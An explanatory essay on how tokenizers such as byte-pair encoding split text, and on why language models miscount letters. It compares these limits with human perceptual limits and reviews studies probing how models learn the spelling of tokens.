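# Tokenization and the limits of how language models perceive text

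## How text becomes tokens

Tokenization converts text into tokens, the numbered chunks that a language model takes in and gives out. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on one. The model receives tokens rather than letters. Each token may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a single byte, and a separate program, the tokenizer, determines where to split the text. Karpathy and Turgutlu (2025), in *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*, a written version of Karpathy's video lecture, blame tokenization for bad spelling, trouble reversing strings, weak arithmetic and poor results outside English. There is less agreement on whether such failures are a shallow fault in the input format, a sign that models perceive text in a way no human does, or, in many cases, largely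 unrelated to tokens.

The best-known of these failures is miscounting the r's in "strawberry". A model may make this mistake because it receives the word as one or a few numbers rather than ten letters, and the numbers do not show which letters they stand for. To count the r's, the model must already have learned how each chunk is spelled, and must then add up the r's across the chunks.

The blog post *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024) discusses a transcript in which ChatGPT answered "two" and repeated the answer when the user asked whether it was sure. When asked to count "straw" and "berry" separately, it found one r in the first and two in the second, added them up to three, and still concluded that the combined word had only two. Since ChatGPT counted both halves correctly, ignorance of the letters cannot be the whole explanation for its wrong total. The post reports the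 same initial answer from GPT-4o, but adds that a slightly different question easily gets the right one. Barolo's *From Tokens to Agents* (2026) describes the failure as one that models had "until recently".

### From characters to numbers and back

Computers already store text as numbers before a tokenizer processes it. The Unicode standard assigns a number to every character (104 to the letter h, for instance), and Karpathy and Turgutlu count 149,813 characters from 161 scripts in version 15.1. UTF-8, the usual encoding on the internet, writes each character as one to four bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. An unaccented English letter takes one byte and a Korean syllable takes three. The tokenizer groups neighbouring bytes into tokens and replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary, the full list of tokens it can produce. The tokenizer of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019,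 turns "Hello world" into the two numbers 15496 and 995.

Inside the model, each token's number selects one row of a table. The row is the token's embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that training adjusts. GPT-2's table has 50,257 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary. The embeddings then pass through the model's layers, which update each token's list of numbers based on the tokens around it. Barolo gives the example of "bank", which starts with the same embedding in a sentence about a river as in one about a deposit, but has a very different representation in each after passing through the layers. After the last layer, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, and the tokenizer turns the resulting numbers back into text.

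Karpathy and Turgutlu stress that the tokenizer and the model are separate and are trained separately. Developers build the tokenizer first, sometimes from a deliberately different collection of text, and then keep it fixed. They typically run all of the model's training text through the tokenizer in advance and may keep only the resulting token numbers. The model therefore receives text only as these numbers, both during training and afterwards.

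### Byte-pair encoding by hand

The usual way to build a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding (BPE). Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found that every model they tested used it. Gage published BPE in 1994 as a data compression method, and Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it to translation software. The procedure starts with a vocabulary of single characters. It counts all pairs of neighbouring tokens in the training text, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, adds that token to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers want.

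Their program comes with a toy corpus that contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. At first the vocabulary consists of ten letters, and the corpus is 79 tokens long. The pair e+s occurs nine times, once in every "newest" and once in every "widest". The pair s+t also occurs nine times, and the program breaks the tie in favour of the pair it counted first.

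| Merge | Count | The four words afterwards | Tokens in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | l o w, l o w e r, n e w e s t, w i d e s t | 79 |
| e + s | 9 | l o w, l o w e r, n e w es t, w i d es t | 70 |
| es + t | 9 | l o w, l o w e r, n e w est, w i d est | 61 |
| l + o | 7 | lo w, lo w e r, n e w est, w i d est | 54 |
| lo + w | 7 | low, low e r, n e w est, w i d est | 47 |

(Sennrich and colleagues also attach a marker to the end of each word, which puts a merge of "est" with the marker in third place. The table leaves the marker out.)

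The order of the merges affects which tokens form. At the start, the pair w+e occurs eight times, more often than l+o. But six of those occurrences are in "newest", and merging e+s into "es" removes them. The count drops to two, and "we" never becomes a token. The token "est" is an English suffix, but the procedure produced it only by counting pairs.

Two of the new tokens, "es" and "lo", already no longer appear on their own in the corpus, because every "es" is now part of an "est" and every "lo" part of a "low". Both stay in the vocabulary because BPE adds tokens and never removes any. Sennrich and colleagues noticed the same with "safeguar", which had been merged into "safeguard" everywhere in their training text. Such leftover fragments are one source of glitch tokens, which make models behave abnormally.

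To encode a new text, the tokenizer breaks it into characters and applies the merges in the order in which it learned them. The word "lowest" does not occur in the toy corpus, but the tokenizer still encodes it in two pieces, low|est. It splits "newest" into n|e|w|est, but the misspelling "newset" remains six single letters because none of the merges apply to it. The vocabulary allows nine splits of "lowest", since there are three ways to compose "low" (l|o|w, lo|w and low) and three ways to compose "est". The split that the tokenizer produces is called the canonical tokenization, and it is normally the only one of the nine that appears in a model's training text.

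### One word, several splits

GPT-4's tokenizer, cl100k_base, splits "strawberry" into three tokens, str|aw|berry. The blog post *strawberry tokenisation* gave the more natural split straw|berry until its author corrected it in December 2025. Electe's *The Strawberry Problem* lists the token numbers as 496, 675 and 15717. When a space precedes the word, as in the middle of an ordinary sentence, the same tokenizer uses a single token for the space and the word together. Clawdemy, a site of lessons on AI, gives that token's number as 73700 in a diagram.

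A space makes such a difference because the text is split into chunks before merging begins. If BPE runs on raw text, it ignores the boundaries between words; in the sample paragraph that Karpathy and Turgutlu use, the first merge joins the letter e to the space after it. GPT-2's developers found that BPE also used up vocabulary on variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". They therefore split the text by a fixed rule first and allowed merges only within a chunk. A typical chunk is a run of letters together with the space before it. Most words in running English have a space before them, so the version with the space is more frequent, and BPE creates tokens from frequent sequences.

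Capitals change the split because "S" and "s" are different bytes. The programmer Simon Willison shows that in an older GPT tokenizer, "The" is token 464 and " the", with a leading space and a lower-case letter, is token 262. The capitalised "Strawberry" cannot begin with the token "str", and the misspelled "strawbery" cannot end with the token "berry", so each becomes a different sequence of tokens from the correct lower-case word. A human reader recognises all of these as slight variations of one word, but the model receives different numbers and has to learn any connection between them.

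Other vocabularies split "strawberry" in different places. Tokenizers change less often than models, however. Willison reports an experiment by William Liu in which seven OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to the GPT-6 family, gave identical token counts on all 31 test texts, so they probably share one tokenizer. A claim about how a model splits "strawberry" is incomplete unless it names the tokenizer and gives the characters around the word.

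### Why developers use subwords

A vocabulary of whole words is never complete. The translation systems that Sennrich and colleagues wanted to improve had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words, and for any other word they used a dictionary or copied the word into the translation unchanged. This works badly for German, whose speakers form compounds such as *Abwasserbehandlungsanlage* (sewage treatment plant) at will. Of 100 rare words from the German training text, 56 were compounds and 21 were names, and most of the 100 could in principle be translated from their parts. Subword units improved on the dictionary method by up to 1.1 points into German and 1.3 into Russian on BLEU, a standard score of overlap with human translations. These gains were modest, but the system could also read and write words absent from its training data, letter by letter if necessary, which mattered more for later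 models. GPT-2 builds its tokens from bytes, so even an unfamiliar symbol takes at most four tokens.

Single bytes would leave nothing unknown either, and Karpathy and Turgutlu think that they would be the ideal input. The obstacle is length. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once (1,024 in GPT-2), and its attention mechanism, through which each token draws on the ones before it, compares every token with all its predecessors. A text that is three times as long therefore needs about nine times as many comparisons. Output becomes slower too, because each token requires another run of the model. Merging shortens the sequence quickly: in Karpathy and Turgutlu's demonstration, 20 merges reduce a blog post from about 24,000 bytes to 19,000 tokens. (Byte-level models, which do without subwords, need special designs to keep this cost down.)

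Real vocabularies are built with far more than 20 merges. Land and Bartolo list 32,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 2, 128,256 for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Google's Gemma. In *The Nordic token tax*, Silfverström (2026) gives about 200,000 for GPT-6.1. Larger vocabularies need more memory and computation because each additional token needs a row in the embedding table and is one more candidate for the model to score at each step. The coarseness of the tokens is therefore a compromise over computing resources that nobody chose with spelling in mind.

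### Differences between languages

The compromise varies widely between languages because merges go to whatever is frequent in the tokenizer's training text, which is usually dominated by English. Silfverström notes that GPT-6.1 encodes "meeting" as one token but its Swedish translation, "mötet", as two (mö|tet). Silfverström's company sent the same 3,000 sentences through twelve recent models from nine laboratories and compared the billed token counts. Swedish needed between 32% and 68% more tokens than English, and Finnish up to twice as many.

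The gap is far wider for languages with less text on the internet. *Inherited Weights* (Camara, 2026) compares seven tokenizers from 2023 and 2024 on 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. Amharic, an Ethiopian language, took up to 10 times as many tokens as English in the older tokenizers and 6.8 times as many in the newest commercial one. Each Amharic character takes up three bytes in UTF-8, so the text starts out longer, and few merges then shorten it. Script is not the only cause. Indigenous languages of South America take 1.6 to 2.7 times as many tokens as English, including Guarani and Quechua, which use Latin letters. A vocabulary that Camara built from Portuguese reduced the excess for these two by about 24%.

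In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett and colleagues (2025) found that a larger vocabulary does not by itself close the gap between languages. The gap narrowed when they chose a suitable vocabulary size for each language or let merges run across the spaces between words, which suggests that the inequality results largely from design decisions.

Speakers of the disadvantaged languages pay more for the same text and can fit less of it into a model's input. The differences also affect what models can perceive. A common English word is often a single token, but an Amharic token may be smaller than one character. Land and Bartolo put tokens that contain only part of a character's bytes in a separate category. So the popular claim that language models receive words instead of letters is roughly true for English but quite wrong for Amharic. If large tokens hide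 letters from a model, they hide the most in the language that the tokenizer compresses best.

### Lossless, but opaque

However coarse the tokens, the text survives the conversion intact. Write *E* for encoding and *D* for decoding. Then for every text *x*,

*D*(*E*(*x*)) = *x*,

which Karpathy and Turgutlu confirm on a sentence from outside their tokenizer's training text. The reverse does not hold. If *t* is a sequence of tokens, *E*(*D*(*t*)) = *t* is true only when *t* is canonical: in the toy vocabulary l|o|w|est decodes to "lowest", and "lowest" encodes to low|est. Some sequences do not even decode to valid text. Token 128 in Karpathy and Turgutlu's tokenizer is a stray piece of a longer character, and on its own it yields only a replacement symbol. Land and Bartolo turn the round trip into a test. They decode each token in a vocabulary, encode the result, and see whether the same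 number comes back; if it does not, ordinary text never produces that token.

The guarantee requires a tokenizer that can fall back on bytes or on a complete set of characters. A tokenizer that replaces unfamiliar characters with a single "unknown" token loses information, a problem Camara had to correct for. The byte-based tokenizers of the GPT models do not have this problem, and the sequence 496, 675, 15717 determines all ten letters of "strawberry" in order.

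But the tokenizer recovers those letters with a table that the model does not receive. Barolo remarks that token numbers mean nothing by themselves. At most, they reflect the order in which BPE created the tokens. If the developers shuffled all the numbers before training and rearranged the tokenizer's table to match, the tokenizer would still restore every text exactly. The model would learn just as well, because a number only selects a row of the embedding table, and the rows ordinarily start with random values. Any other number would have worked equally well for "berry", so 15717 cannot contain the information that the word has two r's. A model that spells the word correctly must have learned the spelling from how the token occurs with others in its training text.

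## Interface artifacts and perceptual limits

A model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry" has received tokens that determine the word's spelling but do not show its individual letters. One explanation is that the input format causes the error, in which case a different format would fix it. Another is that the model has a lasting blind spot. These explanations lead to different expectations about what else the model will get wrong and what could fix it.

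An interface artifact is a failure caused by the format of the input, so changing only the format fixes it. A clerk who can multiply 47 by 19 but not XLVII by XIX has a problem with Roman numerals, not multiplication. But if the clerk had taken an arithmetic course between the two attempts, the later success would be weak evidence that the numerals were the problem.

A perceptual limit is a lasting inability to access features of the input or tell them apart, which affects what the system can do with that input. "Perceive" here means only to take in features of an input and distinguish between them, without implying experience. In this sense, a smoke detector perceives smoke.

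A failure can also be both of these, or neither, since the clerk may just be careless. Whether an inability counts as lasting depends on which parts of the system, including the input format, one is willing to replace.

### Four tests

Availability comes first, because without it much else is hopeless: does the input still contain the missing feature? Write *s*(*x*) for the signal that a system receives from a stimulus *x*, and *f*(*x*) for the feature in question, such as the number of r's in a word. The feature is available if, for any two stimuli *x* and *y*,

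*s*(*x*) = *s*(*y*) implies *f*(*x*) = *f*(*y*).

If two stimuli differ in a feature but produce the same signal, no training or effort can reveal the difference, because everything downstream receives the same input. *Foveated metamers of the early visual system* describes this for a chain of stages in the brain. If an early stage fails to separate two images, no later stage can separate them, and a later stage may also merge images that the early one kept apart. A lossless tokenizer does not cause this loss for any feature of a text, because it always turns different texts into different token sequences.

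The substitution test involves presenting the same content in different units, with nothing else changed, to see whether the failure goes away. If it does, the original units caused it, but continued failure is weaker evidence that they didn't. Unfamiliar units bring their own difficulties, just as a clerk who grew up with Roman numerals might do no better with Arabic numerals on the first day.

One can also keep the units the same and check whether training or writing out steps fixes the failure. If training fixes it, this suggests that the system lacked a skill rather than information. If writing out steps fixes it, the system had the knowledge but could not apply it in one go. For a language model, one go is a single forward pass, which is one run through its layers that produces one output token with no written working.

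Finally, reach is whether the failure affects anything beyond the narrow task. An inability that appears only in a puzzle designed to expose it barely limits what a system can do.

The tests can disagree, and it is easier to see how in people, whose failures of this sort psychologists have measured for decades.

### Colours that look the same

The light that a surface reflects has some intensity at every wavelength. The eye, as *Color constancy in real-world settings* explains, reduces this continuous distribution to three numbers, the responses of the cone cells sensitive to long, middle and short wavelengths. Suppose that one records a spectrum at 31 wavelengths, every 10 nanometres from 400 to 700. Each cone response is then a weighted sum of the 31 intensities *I*(λ),

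*c*ₖ = Σᵢ *w*ₖ(λᵢ) *I*(λᵢ), for *k* = 1, 2, 3.

These are three equations in 31 unknowns, so the spectrum can vary in 28 dimensions without changing any of the three responses, as long as no intensity falls below zero. Different spectra that produce the same three responses are called metamers, and they look identical. The eye doesn't register the difference between them, so no one can learn to see it through practice.

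Metamers are rare among real surfaces, although many are possible in theory. *How many surfaces can you distinguish by color?* compares about 203 million pairs of surfaces in a computer simulation and finds 6.23 indistinguishable pairs in every 100,000 for an observer with normal colour vision. The figure rises to between 85 and 131 for the three kinds of observer who have only two working types of cone, because they register each colour with two cone responses instead of three.

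Changing the input restores some of the lost differences. Foster, Amano and colleagues (2006), in *Frequency of metamerism in natural scenes*, studied 50 images of natural scenes under simulated daylight. According to Zhang, Funt and Mirzaei (2016), between 1% and 10% of the pairs that matched in one phase of daylight became distinguishable in another. Real light helps more because its spectrum varies with direction, so surfaces that match at one angle may differ at another. *Design considerations for the enhancement of human color vision* describes placing a different filter in front of each eye. The two eyes then no longer deliver the same three numbers, which reduces the number of metamers without changing the brain.

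This makes the two definitions overlap. Metamers are the clearest example of a perceptual limit, because the information that distinguishes them never reaches the model. Only a change at the interface can therefore help, and when it does, the failure also meets the definition of an interface artifact. So showing that new input removes a failure is not enough to show that the failure is *merely* an artifact.

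Metamers seem to have little practical effect. *Color constancy in real-world settings* tests whether they disturb colour constancy, the ability to see an object's colour as the same when the light changes. Objects whose colours left more room for mismatches did not show significantly poorer constancy, with correlations between −0.32 and 0.24. But with only 17 objects, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

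### English r and l

Many adult speakers of Japanese find it hard to hear whether an English speaker has said "rock" or "lock". English speakers tell the two consonants apart mainly by the third formant, a resonance of the vocal tract that is lower in frequency for r than for l. This resonance reaches Japanese speakers' ears as well as anyone else's.

Shinohara and Iverson (2018), in *High variability identification and discrimination training for Japanese speakers learning English /r/–/l/*, gave 41 Japanese adults ten half-hour training sessions with feedback. In half the sessions they heard a word and chose between two spellings, 300 times per session. In the other half they picked the odd one out of three sounds. On new words from new speakers, their accuracy for r and l at the start of a word rose from 62.38% to 77.32%, where guessing gives 50%. Gains in earlier training studies also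 stopped at about 15 points. The difficulty is not universal, since 12 of the 55 volunteers already scored above 75% and so did not take part in the training.

Researchers disagree about where the information is lost. Japanese has a single consonant close to English r and l, a quick tap of the tongue, and on one account listeners sort both English sounds into that category. Shinohara and Iverson lean towards the view that the listener's native language distorts the sound before any sorting takes place. Compared with English listeners, Japanese listeners are relatively more sensitive to third-formant differences between two versions of r, where the differences mean nothing, and less sensitive near the boundary with l, where they matter, so the ear can register the cue. Training improved sensitivity at the boundary but also to an irrelevant resonance, so the listeners may simply have become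 more alert to acoustic differences of all kinds.

R and L are easy to tell apart in print because the letters have different shapes, but evidence from speech suggests that the confusion between their sounds is not limited to hearing. By the midpoint of a training programme that consisted entirely of listening, Shinohara and Iverson's participants had lowered the third formant of their own r's by 51 Hz on average and raised that of their l's by 27 Hz, so their difficulty hearing the sounds had been limiting how well they could say them. The confusion may also affect silent reading. In *The KEY to the ROCK*, Ota, Hartsuiker and Haywood showed people pairs of written English words and asked whether the two were related in meaning. Even native speakers gave more false "yes" answers when one word sounded like a word related to the other. Readers evidently draw on sound even when nobody is speaking,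 so a reader for whom "rock" and "lock" sound nearly alike could connect "key" with "rock".

### Speech sounds without an alphabet

A person can tell "cat" from "bat" without knowing that each word has three sounds and that only the first differs. In *Does awareness of speech as a sequence of phones arise spontaneously?*, Morais, Cary and colleagues (1979) tested this knowledge in 60 adults of peasant origin in a poor farming area of Portugal. Thirty could not read, and the other thirty had learned in adult classes at age 15 or later. Each participant was asked either to remove the first sound of an utterance, so that "purso" became "urso" (bear), or to add a sound at the beginning. They were corrected on 15 practice items, but not on the 20 test items that followed. Half of the test items used invented words. For example, participants who were adding a sound had to turn "osa" into "posa".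 Only the invented words give clean evidence, because with real words a participant can search memory for one that sounds similar.

On the invented words, the non-readers were right 19% of the time and the late readers 72%. Half of the non-readers failed every item, while none of the late readers did. Late readers scored similarly whether they had learned to read before or after age 25 (75% and 71%).

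These people were not randomly assigned to reading classes, and those who enrolled may have differed from those who did not. Two other results make it less likely that schooling or general ability explains the gap. Morais and Cary asked 12 non-readers from the same background to reverse the order of two units. They managed 48% of the items when the units were syllables and 9% when they were single sounds, so they could follow instructions of this kind. *Phonemes*, a review of the evidence on speech sounds as mental units, notes that even literate speakers of Mandarin, who have been to school but read a script that is not an alphabet, often lack this awareness. Morais, Bertelson and colleagues (1986) replicated the deletion result with new groups and found the same inability when participants only had to detect a sound. Bertelson, De Gelder and colleagues (1989) gave Brazilian non-readers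 constant feedback and found that they had some success at removing an initial vowel and judging rhymes, but less at removing a consonant.

Non-readers seem largely able to hear the sounds. In *Metaphonological abilities of spanish illiterate adults*, Adrian, Alegria and Morais (1995) asked Spanish non-readers to tell apart minimally different syllables and to delete and reverse sounds. The non-readers were quite good at telling the syllables apart, though *A Review about Functional Illiteracy* lists discrimination among the tasks on which non-readers do worse. In 1979, Morais and colleagues wrote that their results were irrelevant to the units people use unconsciously when they listen, and concerned only conscious access to those units. In the terms of the definition above, the non-readers could tell the features apart but could not gain access to them.

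How far the deficit extends is hard to establish. The review of functional illiteracy also reports weaker naming, oral comprehension and verbal fluency in people who never went to school. But school teaches much more than the alphabet, and the gap in fluency can disappear when people are asked to list things found in a supermarket.

### Letters that fluent readers miss

Learning to read makes people more aware of the individual sounds in speech, but it also makes some letters harder to notice. A seventeen-word sentence that begins "Finished files are the result of years of scientific study" contains six f's, but most people report four or five, according to *The effect of prose context on visual search for letters* (Schindler, 1978). Three of the six are in the word "of".

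Schindler also gives the figures from Healy's 1976 experiment, in which readers searched a 100-word passage for the letter t. The word "the" contained 28% of the t's but accounted for 62% of the ones readers missed, so they were about four times as likely to miss a t in "the" as a t elsewhere. Researchers call this the missing-letter effect, and *What a Simple Letter-Detection Task Can Tell Us About Cognitive Processes* reviews five decades of work on it.

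Healy proposed that fluent readers take in very common words as single units, without registering each letter. Alternatively, readers may pass quickly over words like "the" and "of" because these serve mainly to hold a sentence together. If so, the effect should disappear when the words don't form a sentence. Schindler had 200 students circle target letters in ordinary passages and in the same words in scrambled order. In ordinary prose, they missed 13.65% of the targets in function words (articles, prepositions and the like) and 2.83% in other words. In scrambled text, they missed 11.07% and 3.41%. The gap shrank from about 11 points to under 8, so sentence structure contributes to the effect, but most of the effect remained without it.

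Trying harder does not clearly prevent these errors. Schindler told half of the students to search letter by letter and ignore the meaning, but they made the same errors as the rest. They also recognised as many words from the passages in a surprise test afterwards, so they had either disregarded the instruction or been unable to stop themselves from reading. *Mind wandering in text comprehension under dual-task conditions* reports that readers whose attention drifts miss more letters overall, but the extra misses are not concentrated in common words. Children at first-grade reading level do not show the effect. It develops with fluency, so more reading practice is unlikely to remove it.

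The letters are on the page, and a reader who spells out "t, h, e" finds the t at once. Beyond letter searches, the effect probably matters most to proofreaders, and for everyone else it seems to be a minor drawback of reading quickly.

### Which of these a token resembles

The four failures have little in common except that each is lasting, or at least hard to correct, and prevents a person from distinguishing or accessing something in the world.

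| Case | Is the feature in the input? | Do other units help? | Do training or step-by-step work help? | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metamers | No | Yes, in part (other light, filters) | No | Apparently small |
| English r and l | Yes | Yes, in print | Training helps in part | Speech, possibly reading |
| Speech sounds in non-readers | Yes | Yes, if the units are syllables | Yes, learning to read | Uncertain |
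| Letters in "the" | Yes | Scrambled text helps slightly | Spelling out helps; more reading does not | Proofreading |

"Perceptual limit" therefore covers at least lost information, blurred categories, and units that a person can take apart only with a learned skill. Showing that a model has a perceptual limit tells us fairly little unless we also specify which kind it is.

Lost information is the least plausible explanation for perceptual limits that come from tokens, since tokenization is normally lossless. Only a tokenizer with a catch-all "unknown" token produces metamers, which are different texts that become the same tokens because they differ only in which unfamiliar characters they contain.

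Blurring is also a poor analogy for what happens at a model's input. A Japanese listener may mistake "rock" for "lock", but a model receives the two words as distinct token IDs. If a model blurs anything, it must do so later, in the embeddings and layers that training shapes.

The non-readers are a closer comparison. They use words fluently and tell them apart, but they need specific training to break them into sounds. A model that knows what "berry" means but has not learned that it contains two r's is in a similar position. The difference is that a spoken word is a series of sounds, which a teacher can point out to a pupil, while a token number has no parts to attend to. In this respect it is more like a written Chinese character, which a reader can know well without being aware of the consonants and vowels in its pronunciation.

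The way fluent readers process "the" is another partial analogy. They learn to read frequent words as units, much as byte-pair encoding merges frequent sequences into tokens, and in both cases the letters of the most common words are the hardest to access. But a reader can look again, more slowly, at the individual letters, which are missing from the model's input. The model can write the word out one letter at a time and then count, but only if it has already learned the spelling.

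## How models learn the spelling of tokens

Training text contains plenty of indirect evidence from which a model could learn the spelling of a token like "berry", although people seldom write down how ordinary words are spelled, because any reader can see it. Some of this evidence exists because the tokenizer does not always split a word in the same place.

### Clues to spelling in ordinary text

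Some texts spell words out. When somebody writes "t h e", each letter becomes its own token, often close to the word itself. Dictionaries and alphabetical lists put words with the same first letter side by side. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, doubted that either source explains much. If models learned spelling mainly from spelled-out words, the letters of frequent tokens should be easiest to detect, but those of rarer tokens were slightly easier. If they learned it mainly from alphabetical lists, the first letter should be clearly easier to detect than the others, but in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, it was barely easier than the second (95.2% against 94.5%).

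Typos are a more promising source of information about spelling. In the toy vocabulary, "newest" ends in the token "est", but the tokenizer splits the typo "newset" into single letters. Both appear in similar sentences, so learning to predict the text that follows them can lead a model to connect "est" with the letters e, s and t. A hyphen that splits a word at the end of a printed line has a similar effect if it remains in the training text, because the tokenizer then encodes the two halves of the word separately.

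Rare forms of a word also split differently from common ones. Kaushal and Mahowald give the example of "dictionary", which the GPT tokenizer keeps as a single token when a space precedes it but splits into d|ictionary when none does. The plural without a space becomes d|iction|aries, and the typo "dicionary" becomes d|icion|ary. They roughly estimate that a word of this length, counting all its forms and misspellings, is split in over 200 different ways in one sixth of the Pile, a large collection of training text. Many of these splits share no tokens. A model could memorise each connection between splits separately, but learning the letters in each token covers all the connections at once, including those to splits that weren't in its training data.

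To test this idea, they trained simple word embeddings, without any layers on top, on text in which they split a share of the words at random. They then measured how well a classifier could tell from an embedding whether the token contains a given letter, on a scale where guessing scores about 50. The score rose from 63.2 with the standard splits to 66.0 when 5% of words had random ones, and fell to 62.3 at 50%. The gain is small, though it held up across repeated runs. (In full language models, Sims, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *StochasTok*, likewise found that training on varied splits teaches finer spelling detail.)

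Grammar also helps predict some letters. About 12% of English words contain a y, but 85% of adverbs do, so a model that has learned which tokens are adverbs can guess the y without knowing any spelling. A classifier given only grammatical labels for each token, such as the part of speech, scored 61.2, well above chance but far below the same classifier's score with GPT-J's full embeddings.

Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, separated several of these clues by training small models on altered English. In one condition, they replaced every letter at random each time it appeared, so "she" might become "xwe" in one place and "dmj" in another. This removed all regularities of spelling. When whole words served as tokens, the embeddings therefore contained no information about letters, and the classifier scored 50.0%. With BPE tokens, it scored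 58.2%.

The extra information came from the merge rules. In the toy vocabulary, e+s is the first merge, so inside a word the tokenizer never leaves a token that ends in e next to one that begins with s. The letters at the edges of tokens therefore affect which tokens can follow one another. A model trained to predict the next token learns this pattern, which carries a little information about spelling. When Sato and Sasano destroyed such patterns by swapping tokens at random, accuracy dropped to chance.

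On unaltered English, the scores were 66.7% with BPE and 61.2% with whole words. Spelling conventions also contribute, such as the rule that "ck" hardly ever begins a word. Sato and Sasano isolated their effect by cutting words into blocks of three letters, so that merges played no part. The classifier scored at chance (50.1%) for blocks at the start of a word but reached 80.3% for later blocks, which the preceding letters constrain. Meaning matters even when every word is one token, since words such as "slip", "slide" and "slope" share letters and occur in similar contexts. Stripping endings like "-ed" and "-ly" from the training text lowered the whole-word score from 61.2% to 57.3%. However, the experiments did not control for word lists in the web text, and the models were tiny by current standards, so it is unknown how much each clue contributes relative to the others in a large model.

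### Reading letters off embeddings

A token's embedding, like its spelling, is the same in every context, so researchers first looked for spelling information in embeddings. In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) built a probe that takes one embedding and writes out the token letter by letter. They kept the embeddings fixed, trained the probe on 32,000 tokens from a model's vocabulary and tested it on 1,000 others. The probe spelled 31.8% of the test tokens exactly for RoBERTa-Large, 32.9% for a medium-sized GPT-2 and 40.9% for AraBERT-Large, an Arabic model. When they gave it random numbers instead of embeddings, it spelled none of the tokens exactly.

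Part of this success came from similarities between related words, since a probe trained on "dog" can predict the spelling of "dogs". Itzhak and Levy therefore removed from the training set the tokens most similar to the test tokens and any that shared a dictionary form with them. The scores fell to 17.7%, 16.5% and 19.5%. These scores are still remarkable because the probe must get every letter right, but they are far below what we would expect if the models had learned how their vocabularies are spelled.

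They also asked whether a model benefits from knowing the spelling in advance. Before training a copy of RoBERTa-Large, they adjusted its embeddings until a new probe could spell 93.5% of unseen tokens. Within 1,000 training steps, this model and an ordinary one predicted missing words equally well. Either models learn the spelling they need very quickly or they need little of it for ordinary prediction. By contrast, *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), which adds letter information to the embeddings by a different method, reports consistent gains across model sizes and standard benchmarks, most of which have no obvious connection with spelling.

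In an easier test, Kaushal and Mahowald trained a classifier for each letter of the alphabet to decide from a token's embedding whether the token contains that letter, using equal numbers of tokens with and without it. They reported a score of 93.7 for GPT-J. Sato and Sasano noticed that this figure matches only the result for the letter z in Kaushal and Mahowald's chart. When they measured all letters, GPT-J scored 88.0%. Longer tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so a classifier can raise its score by judging length instead of spelling. With token lengths matched, GPT-J scored 84.0% and GPT-2 scored 75.5%.

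Even a perfect score on this task would not be enough to recover a token's spelling. A classifier for r gives the same answer for "straw", which has one r, and "berry", which has two, and it does not indicate the order of the letters.

Such probes would also miss spellings that a model stores outside its embeddings. A probe is tested on tokens it has not seen, so it succeeds only if the embeddings of many tokens encode letters in the same way. A model might instead store each token's spelling separately in its layers, as it stores the capital of each country, and use the embedding only to look up the spelling.

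The letters of a token can be in one of three states. They are *absent* if nothing in the model connects them with the token, in which case no prompt will bring out the spelling except by luck. They are *stored but need retrieval* if the layers can produce them from the token's identity, given a suitable prompt. They are *directly readable* if a simple rule that works across tokens can find them in the numbers the model already has at that point.

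### Where the later letters come from

*Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) starts from the observation that models can spell out whole tokens but often fail to name the letter at a given position. The study covers Llama 3, Gemma, Qwen2.5 and Amber, each with about seven billion parameters. Hiraoka and Inui took the lower-case tokens in each vocabulary that begin a word and have at least five letters, which gave between 6,130 and 47,833 tokens per model. They left out words split into several tokens because a split like token|s reveals the final letter.

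The prompt showed a few examples, such as "hello" followed by its letters separated by spaces, and then a new token to spell. Llama 3 spelled 94.41% of its tokens correctly, and Amber spelled 58.86%. All four models got the first letter right more than 94% of the time. Accuracy declined with each further letter but stayed above 70% up to the fifth. In most cases, then, the models have information about a token's letters.

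Hiraoka and Inui trained a probe for each of the first five letter positions to predict the letter from a token's embedding alone, then tested the probes on tokens they had not been trained on. The probes identified the first letter over 80% of the time in Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2.5. Their accuracy fell steadily for later letters, and much faster than the accuracy of the models' own spelling. At the fifth letter, the models clearly had information that the probe could not find in the embedding.

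Researchers used a probe to find where in the model the next letter becomes available. Suppose that the model has received "token" and has already written "t o". At the position of that "o", each layer computes numbers that lead up to the next output, which should be "k". The researchers tested how accurately the probe could predict the "k" from these numbers, one layer at a time. Accuracy was moderate in the early layers, dipped, and then rose sharply at what they call the breakthrough layer, about 45% of the way through Llama 3. It was almost perfect by the last layers, which is expected because the last layer has to contain the model's next output. The sudden rise about halfway through is more informative, because it suggests that the letter becomes available there.

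Two other measurements support this location. In three of the four models, the layer that attends most strongly to the original token is the breakthrough layer itself, as one would expect if the model retrieves the word's spelling there. Hiraoka and Inui also identified the neurons (individual units in the layers) that contribute most to each letter. Those for the first letter were concentrated in the middle layers, and those for later letters near the end. Switching off the 100 most influential neurons in Llama 3 did little damage to its spelling of the first two letters but considerably more from the third onwards.

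Amber is the exception. Its embeddings reveal little even about the first letter, and its attention does not peak at the breakthrough. The paper treats it as a special case, which may be right, but one exception among only four models makes the general pattern less certain than the paper suggests.

They conclude that embeddings do not fully encode a token's letters. Their probe measures something different from that of Kaushal and Mahowald, who found that GPT-J's embeddings indicate whether a token contains a letter almost as well when the letter comes second as when it comes first. The results seem to conflict, but an embedding may indicate fairly well *which* letters a token contains and only poorly *where* they are, and spelling requires both.

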